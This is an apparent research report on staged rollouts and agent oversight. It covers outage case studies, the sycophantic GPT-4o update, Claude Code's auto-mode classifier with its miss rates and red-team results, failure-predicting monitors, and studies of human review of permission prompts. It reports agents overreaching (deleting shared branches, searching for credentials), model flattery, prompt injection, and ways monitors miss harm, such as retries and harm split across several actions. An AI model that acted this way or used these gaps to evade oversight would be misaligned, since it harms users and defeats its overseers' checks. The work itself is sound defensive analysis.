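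Cloudflare (2025) reports that the first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC and an automatic test detected the problem within three minutes, but most traffic did not recover until 14:30. Much of the delay came from a wrong diagnosis, as staff at first suspected an attack. The database change was gradual, but the list went to every machine at once. A new list was generated every five minutes, sometimes from an updated part of the database and sometimes not, so the entire network kept failing and recovering. If only a few machines had received each new list, the failures would have been confined to them, and comparing them with the other machines would have made the cause much easier to find.

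The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly published weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The company was gradually increasing the amount of data its firewall could examine. An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, so engineers turned it off. This second change went through the global configuration system and exposed a years-old programming error (Cloudflare, 2025). For about 25 minutes, requests failed for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

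The change reached the whole network within a minute, and the automatic alerts came two minutes later, so even a perfect response to them could only have shortened the outage. The error affected only customers with both an older version of the traffic software and a particular set of firewall rules. A canary release might have contained it, but only if the first group included some of those customers.

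Cloudflare completed a repair programme in 2026, after another outage in February. The company describes a new system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

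When a bad file does arrive, Cloudflare's software now also keeps using the last working configuration where it can. If there is none, the software either lets traffic through with fewer features or blocks it, depending on a choice made in advance. Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a fault in the copy for free users does not affect the others. The company expects that the November file would now fail at an early stage and affect only a small percentage of traffic.

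### Faults that a canary does not catch

As in the TGN1412 trial, harm can appear too late for the pauses between stages to help. In one of Gandalf's cases, machines in the canary group began to crash 24 to 72 hours after receiving a network update. A five-stage release with six hours between stages would have reached everyone just as the first crashes began. Gandalf caught the fault because the update was still in the canary group and the slower analysis covered a long enough period.

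On 29 October 2025, a staged rollout failed to catch incompatible configuration data in Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic. Microsoft says the data passed every health check because the failure occurred only later. By then, the system had saved the faulty data as its "last known good" copy, the version it would normally use to recover. According to InfoQ (2025), the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected services including Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live.

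Some faults stay hidden, however long the stages last, until another change exposes them. BTW Media reports that on 29 May 2025 Google began releasing new code for checking usage limits, one region at a time. The code could not handle blank fields, but the staged release did not reveal this because no rule had blank fields until someone added one on 12 June. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), that rule reached every region within seconds and repeatedly crashed the programs that read it.

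Other faults are too rare to notice in any one group. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes on a normal day and an update doubles that rate. In a group of 1,000 machines, the average rises from one crash a day to two, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Across 100 such groups, it rises from 100 to 200, which is unmistakable. Gandalf combines data from many groups for this reason. But by the time enough machines have the update to reveal such a fault, the canary stage is long over, so monitoring has to continue through the later stages.

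A release can also cause harm outside the canary group. Dauginis and Chen describe releases that changed the format of shared data so that only the new version could read it. The old version began to fail, so the canary group had fewer errors than the comparison group, and the releases looked like improvements on the health measures. CloudKitchens now also follows whole transactions through all of its important services during a release. This can also reveal that a function was accidentally removed, which leaves nothing to compare in the canary group.

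Finally, people can overrule a correct warning. Gandalf once halted an update to an Azure service because another component was failing. The team responsible thought the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let the update continue to the pilot regions. Gandalf halted it again, and a closer look showed that the update was at fault. At Google, users have also dismissed failed canaries and released broken versions. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the long Azure Front Door outage, a manual override let another faulty configuration past a block, which mainly affected customers in Europe and Africa.

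False alarms encourage such overrides, and Gandalf does make mistakes. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. A later update to another component failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the later update. To help engineers judge its decisions, Gandalf shows them which faults occurred and where, and how the figures changed after the update.

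### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that failed to prevent this.

OpenAI had first given the model to a small number of users. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version, and the automatic tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

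A larger or longer trial with the same measures would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. People often enjoy agreement, so a fault like flattery can raise a model's ratings. The update had also added users' ratings to the signals that guided the model's training, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of approval the model had been trained to get.

The problem became clear within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In that first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over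 time.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers' judgement. People have to recognise a type of harm before they can build a measure for it, and in this case the testers' judgement gave a better indication of the problem than the figures did.

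### How far this applies to agents

A canary release tests one fixed change on many similar machines. An agent that writes a script and runs it on 10,000 customer records is doing nearly the same thing, and the main risk is that the later records differ from the earlier ones. If the agent instead reads each record and decides what to do with it, its behaviour can also change during the run. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can fall as its earlier errors build up in its context. A good first stage is then weaker evidence that the rest will go well, so the checks have to continue.

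A plan of dependent steps may have no repeated steps, and it produces far fewer data points than a gradual software release. A plan with twenty steps cannot supply the 50 values per measure that Davidovich and Chamley recommend unless each step produces many results.

Such a plan can sometimes be reorganised so that a canary works. Google advises that in systems that process long jobs, a canary should last at least as long as one complete unit of work. Suppose an agent has to refund 2,000 customers, and each refund involves looking up the order, calculating the amount, sending the payment and writing to the customer. If the agent finishes each step for everyone before starting the next, it takes 4,000 actions before sending the first payment. If it instead takes ten customers through all four steps first, a reviewer can examine ten finished refunds after 40 actions. The other 1,990 refunds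 then repeat a process that has worked from start to finish. However, some tasks, such as moving a company's only database to a new server, do not divide into separate cases.

Many agents' tasks also lack a comparison group, which matters a great deal when the outcome depends on other people. If an agent rewrites a shop's only product page on a Friday and sales fall on Saturday, nobody can tell from those two days whether the new text caused the drop. If the shop had 200 product pages, the agent could rewrite a random 20 and leave the others unchanged for a week for comparison. A comparison group is hardly needed for records that nobody else is editing, because any difference from the original must come from the agent.

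An agent's actions can also disrupt systems it never touches. An agent might convert every telephone number correctly but break the company's dialling software, which expects the old format. A check on the edited records would find nothing wrong. As with the CloudKitchens releases, someone has to test the process that uses the data, for example by placing a few calls. It also helps to check what should have stayed the same, such as the number of records and the contents of the other fields.

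The GPT-4o case is a reason not to rely on an agent's report of its own success, or on the satisfaction of a user who has seen only that report. If both would look just as good after a harmful run, they can't be used to detect harm, however many stages the run has.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare staged the changes they thought of as software and exempted others that could do just as much damage. An agent's owner could easily make a similar mistake by sizing stages by the number of actions. Correcting one customer's address takes one action, and so does changing the template for every future invoice. Stages won't limit the damage from a wrong template, because that one change affects every customer. The owner can require a check before the change, or have the agent apply the new template to a few invoices first.

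## Automatic monitors that can halt a running agent

An automatic monitor can check an agent's actions at any hour and stop the agent without waiting for a person. Some monitors check whether the next action is acceptable, and others predict from the run so far whether the agent will fail. Only the first kind would stop an agent that deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space, because that agent may still finish its own task perfectly. The second kind could stop an agent that keeps rereading the same file, which breaks no rule but wastes time.

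### How Claude Code judges an action

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode judges actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

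Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

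Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside any permission the user has given for a very broad class of commands, such as all Python scripts, because it would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

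The classifier is itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving a bad action, and leaving out the results keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in the system or made it up.

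Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the explanations and results, but it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier checks more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. It is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, even if the wording looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script.

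The check has a fast pass and a slow pass. In the fast pass, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the model allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same information again and reasons about it before giving a final answer. Most actions clear the fast pass, so the system rarely spends time on reasoning.

### What the classifier blocked and missed

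Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
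| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow pass releases about 95% of the ordinary actions that the fast pass would have blocked, and about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the fast pass caught. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate. It represents only about nine misses in 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

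Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, later attacked auto mode with simulated dangerous actions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. For example, the classifier now receives a list of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

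Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. In Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access to the computer and 5.8% when Auto-review was on. Full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole difference.

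### Why a block does not have to end the run

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% would stop most long runs if every block ended the run. Over 500 ordinary actions, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 others, so only about one block in six would be correct.

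When the monitor blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to look for a safer route, not to work around the block. A false block therefore usually wastes only one attempt. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In a scripted run, where nobody can answer, it ends the process instead.

If false blocks were independent, the chance of any three given actions all being blocked by mistake would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row are therefore a strong sign that the agent keeps attempting something the classifier won't allow, rightly or wrongly. Twenty blocks in total are weaker evidence, since false blocks alone would reach that number after about 5,000 actions on average. An agent that corrected the 10,000 customer records with a separate database call for each could reach the limit halfway through without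 doing anything wrong.

The retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. Suppose an agent tries three different ways of reaching the same forbidden result, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each. At least one attempt would then succeed 43% of the time. The classifier probably judges similar attempts alike, so the real figure should be lower. Even so, letting the agent retry makes more sense after a minor overreach than after an attempt to delete a live database, which should halt the run at once.

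### Predicting that a run will fail

A monitor that predicts failure is usually built on a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step, often by estimating the chance that the agent will succeed. An obvious rule is to halt the run when this estimate falls below 1%, on the assumption that this would stop no more than 1% of the runs that would have succeeded.

*E-valuator* shows that this belief is wrong even if every estimate is accurate. If 9,900 out of 10,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 have a 50% chance, about 50 runs in each group will succeed. The rule halts all 9,900 runs in the larger group and so loses about half the successes.

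The E-valuator method instead asks how much more typical a series of scores is of failing runs than of successful ones. This number is called the density ratio, and it plays the same role as the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. The developer first collects finished runs, labels each as a success or a failure, and divides them into two halves. One half trains a simple statistical model that estimates the chance of success from all the scores up to a given step. Bayes' rule then gives the density ratio:

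ratio = (estimated chance of failure / estimated chance of success) × (share of successful runs / share of failed runs)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, and after the third step of a new run the model estimates a 20% chance of success. The ratio is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6, so scores like these are six times as common in runs that fail as in runs that succeed.

If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and halting a run when the ratio reached 20 would keep false halts to 5%. But the ratio is only an estimate, so E-valuator uses the second half of the data to set the threshold. It records the highest ratio each successful run in that half reached, sorts these peaks, and chooses one near the top as the threshold. It halts a new run if the ratio exceeds this threshold at any step.

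The developer chooses two error levels: the share of successful runs that the monitor may halt, and the chance that unusual calibration runs will set the threshold so low that the monitor halts more than that share. When both are 5%, the second half of the data must contain at least 59 successful runs. With *n* successful runs, the chance that even the highest peak is too low is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. The same formula applies to a clean first stage.

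With exactly 59 successful runs in that half, the threshold is their highest peak, so the monitor halts only runs that look worse than all of them. If the agent succeeds half the time, the developer needs about 236 labelled runs in total. Setting both error levels to 1% raises the minimum from 59 to 459.

### How well the predictions worked

Researchers at Genentech, MIT and Johns Hopkins tested *E-valuator* on six sets of problems, three in mathematics and three covering general, medical and academic questions. They used two agents that called tools and one model that reasoned step by step. The method kept false halts within the chosen limit on all six, usually with a few hundred labelled runs. With only 100, the results varied more.

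On one set of general questions, with a limit of 40% on false halts, E-valuator halted 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Halting whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 40% stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones. A single calibrated threshold on the raw scores stopped only 12% of the successful runs but only 36% of the failing ones.

These rates would be hard to accept with a reliable agent. If 90 of 100 runs would succeed, E-valuator would halt about 8 of the 10 failing runs and 28 of the 90 good ones, so more than three quarters of the halts would be mistakes. A stricter limit would reduce these mistakes but let more failing runs continue.

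The saving in computation was also modest. On one set of mathematics problems, the model got 57% of the answers right when every run finished. With early halts, it got 49% right and used 84% of the tokens. It therefore kept 86% of its correct answers, hardly more than the roughly 84% it would have kept if 16% of the problems had been skipped at random. The study also reports a better result on one dataset, with up to 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens. Such a monitor would be more valuable where a failing run does damage as well as wasting tokens.

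Weak verifiers explain much of this. Given one successful and one failing run, they would score the successful one higher 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. E-valuator can limit false halts with any verifier, but it can't detect failures that the verifier's scores don't reflect.

### A simpler rule

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether the density ratio is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. For each candidate threshold, they count the successful calibration runs it would have flagged, add one, and divide by the total number of successful calibration runs plus one. They choose the highest threshold for which the result stays within the false-alarm limit. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful calibration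 runs. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, and a stricter guarantee needs more data.

On mathematics problems, the single threshold caught about as many wrong answers as E-valuator but caught them sooner, typically about halfway through the solution. In tests on harmful conversations, each method caught more cases than the other in one of the two datasets, but the single threshold was faster in both.

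This conflicts with the E-valuator study, where a single threshold caught fewer failures and usually caught them later. The studies used different models and verifiers, which may explain some of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues also measured speed only on the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that catches additional failures late in a run looks slower even though it misses fewer.

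The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. In one conversation dataset, Schirmer and colleagues used a verifier trained to detect harm as the text appeared, and the monitors caught nearly every harmful case. In the other dataset, they used a general safety classifier, and the monitors caught fewer than 80%. For mathematics, they also replaced the verifier with the model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no extra computation. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, the share of wrong answers caught then fell from over 90% to about 50%.

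Both studies ran their tests on mathematics, questions and conversations, not on agents acting in the world. Some of E-valuator's agents called tools, but only to answer questions. A run failed if its answer was wrong, and that is much easier to label than whether a run left a company's database in a bad state.

### Advice instead of a halt

LivePlan, a system by Liu and colleagues, monitors agents that edit real code. Its triggered advice is what did better than advice every five steps. It uses fixed rules instead of a verifier to detect ten patterns of trouble. For five of them, such as submitting a fix without testing it or repeating the same cycle of actions, it blocks the next step. For the other five, such as spending too long on one phase of the work, it lets the step go ahead and adds advice for the agent.

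One rule raises an alarm when the agent spends more than seven steps in a row on the same phase. In runs without advice, the longest such stretch averaged 5.6 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.6 when it didn't. Because these averages are so close, the rule is bound to flag some runs that would have succeeded.

Agents solved 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks with LivePlan than without it, depending on the model and the benchmark. The strongest model gained the least, about 5 points. Some tasks come out differently from one attempt to the next, so Liu and colleagues also measured the gains on only the tasks where two attempts without LivePlan had the same result. Those gains were about 3 to 10 points.

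Advice can also make an agent fail a task it can solve unaided. On the harder benchmark, agents using LivePlan failed a total of 11 such tasks across three models, compared with 44 when they received advice every five steps. The rules ran in a few milliseconds, and the advice cost between 1 and 6 cents per task.

LivePlan's alarms were far too frequent for each one to halt the agent. With the strongest model on the harder benchmark, LivePlan asked for advice on 83% of tasks, although the model could solve 52.5% of them unaided. At least 35.5% of all tasks must therefore have raised an alarm even though the model could solve them. If each alarm had ended the run, the agent would have lost at least two thirds of the tasks it could solve. Mistaken advice does much less damage because the agent can often still finish.

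LivePlan lets the agent take the step anyway after five blocks in a row, whereas Claude Code stops the agent after three. Both choices are reasonable, because LivePlan's blocks prevent wasted effort in a test, where a bad fix harms nobody, while Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that could do lasting harm.

### Unfamiliar tasks and rare harm

The guarantees on false halts hold only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and they can fail just because the new tasks are longer. Suppose that at each step of a good run, the score has an independent 0.5% chance of dipping below the threshold. About 5% of good ten-step runs would then raise a false alarm, compared with 39% of good 100-step runs. A developer who calibrates a monitor on short tasks should therefore recalibrate it before using it on long ones.

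A new model can also invalidate the calibration, because its successful runs may receive different scores. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Schirmer and colleagues can set their threshold to limit missed faults instead of false alarms by applying the same calculation to failing runs. A 5% limit requires at least 19 labelled failures. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are easy to collect, but if an agent does serious harm in one run out of 1,000, finding 19 examples would take about 19,000 labelled runs. Anthropic had only 52 examples of real overreaching actions because these are also rare.

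Simulated examples are easier to produce, but they may not resemble real harm. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the simulated leaks and 17% of the real overreaching actions. The two sets contain different kinds of behaviour, so the gap doesn't measure how unrealistic the simulations were. Still, a developer who tested only the simulated leaks would have expected far fewer misses.

### Harm spread over several actions

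Some harm comes from a combination of actions that look acceptable one at a time. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into its project folder to prepare a report. Later, it adds everything in the folder to the files for a website. When it then publishes the website, as the user asked, the customer list becomes public.

Claude Code's classifier can detect some combinations of actions. If the agent joins several commands into one line, the classifier treats them as a single action. It also receives the agent's earlier tool calls, so it can connect a script with the command that runs it. But it doesn't receive the tools' results, so it may not recognize that a file with an ordinary name contains customer data. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so a harmful change can build up there over many edits before any check takes place.

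Dividing work among several agents makes such harm harder to detect. A main agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. A classifier that watches the subagent would mistake the main agent's instruction for a request from the user, so a task the user never wanted would appear authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning for the main agent, but by then the subagent has already acted.

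A verifier follows the whole run, but it usually scores progress towards the goal rather than safety. If the agent builds the website correctly but publishes the customer list with it, the score may stay high to the end. The E-valuator study suggests using its method to detect unsafe runs as well. That would require runs labelled as safe or unsafe and a verifier that scores safety.

Running totals can catch harm that builds up over many small actions. If an agent may give refunds of up to $50 without approval, 400 refunds of $40 would each pass a check on single actions but add up to $16,000. A simple program could halt the agent when the total reaches $1,000. It could also limit the number of records deleted or people emailed, but only if the owner has thought of counting them.

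For other combinations, a check at the end of a stage can compare the state of the system with its state at the start. In the website example, the monitor could list every file about to become public and search each one for customer data. This check must run before the agent publishes the site, because afterwards nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

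## How well people review an agent's actions

Claude Code returns the decision to the user after its classifier blocks an agent three times in a row. Other products ask a person from the start. Both depend on people noticing when a request is wrong. Several studies in 2026 tested whether they do, and the results varied widely with how rare the dangerous requests were and what the screen showed.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

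Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with manual approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

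The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed steady.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having both review every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

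Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not risking their own projects and may have approved commands more readily than a developer with a live database at stake, but people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. However, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test, so indiscriminate blocking does not explain its lead. Testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier.

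The decline over a session is weaker evidence, because testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### What users do with permission prompts

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate does not prove that people review prompts carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

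The contrast with plans is more informative, because it suggests that people read plans and respond to them. But part of the gap exists because plans more often give users something to object to. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have just remembered a requirement, and a single command seldom raises such issues.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those cases the user had let actions run without any prompt. These reports can't show how often running without prompts leads to damage, because they only cover cases where damage occurred.

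Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

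The experiment is much better evidence than this comparison, in which users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Manual approval was still the default, so the people in auto mode had chosen it, and they may have had different tasks or set them up more carefully. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall (3 × 2.4% = 7.2%).

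### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, from February 2026, shows how habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. At around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions were also more common among experienced users. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and the most experienced interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds.)

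Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations for these figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The experienced users may also be people who supervised differently from the start. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February was a heavy user, averaging about five a day.

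People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but others were only about speed or convenience, so the reasons don't establish how well people review an agent's actions either. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

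A low rate of interruptions is not necessarily bad. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of supervision. The share of harmful actions that users stop in time would be a better measure, but the study did not record it.

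In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. Those with more experience of agents did no better than the others. Skill in Python did seem to matter, since beginners fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents may change how people supervise without making them better at finding errors.

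### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied this problem in two forms. In vigilance research, people watch for brief signals, such as a radar blip. In visual search, an image stays in view until the person decides whether it contains a target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction and notes that the vigilance research also suggests people find rare items less often. Watching an agent work, ready to interrupt it, is a vigilance task. Answering a permission prompt is more like a visual search, because the prompt stays open until the person responds.

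Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often images contained a target in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation for the effect, which involves two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say that they see one, although their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changes. The effect tends to be stronger when they learn after each answer whether it was right, because they come to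 expect nothing after a long series of correct "nothing there" answers. Permission prompts probably affect people similarly, since the agent nearly always carries on without trouble after an approval.

People catch many more dangerous commands when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, but only 12% of the obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's testers, who had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command, missed 86%. The two groups saw different commands and the game warned its players, so the rarity of threats can't explain the whole gap.

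Alertness also seems to fade quickly after an obvious error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some of the agent's errors made the automatic checks fail, so nobody could overlook them. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Both samples are small.

### How many requests to send

The square-root rule for spacing checks is a poor guide when the reviewer is this unreliable, because it calls for more frequent checks, which could make the reviewer less attentive. In the earlier example, the best interval was 32 actions with a perfect check. If each check had only a 13.6% chance of catching an error, the best interval would fall to about 9 actions, because an error would usually survive several checks. If the catch rate then dropped to 5%, the best interval would fall to about 5 actions.

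*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires. It contrasts a person who gets five requests a day and reads each one carefully with a person who gets 500 and is likely to approve a dangerous one out of habit. In the model, a system that sends every action to a person is less safe than one that sends fewer. This result comes from a calculation, not a test with people.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives less reason for optimism. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model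 allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second 53.9%. With fewer prompts to review, the second group spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about 8 for the first, but was not stricter. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%.

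Sending reviewers fewer requests saves time, but it may not improve their answers much unless something else changes too. The time saved can go into choosing better moments for checks and preparing better information for reviewers.

### Which decisions need a person

People already concentrate on plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the work, and continue as they verify the results. A checkpoint at the plan therefore fits how people already work, as long as checks during the run catch mistakes in carrying it out.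 Most of Zhou and colleagues' participants preferred checks during the run.

It also makes sense for a person to review irreversible actions. In Anthropic's autonomy study, a model classified only 0.8% of agents' tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person had to approve only those, an agent with a typical mix of tasks would need about eight approvals per 1,000 actions. Automatic review can already make interruptions this rare. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode.

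A person can also decide only on the actions that a monitor has flagged, so dangerous requests make up a much larger share of what they see. In the earlier example, where one action in 1,000 was dangerous, about one in six of the actions the classifier blocked would be dangerous.

A person reviewing an agent's commands may let dangerous ones through. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. A clear warning might have made them more careful, but for the worst acts it is safer not to offer an approve button. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve leaks of code or secrets, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

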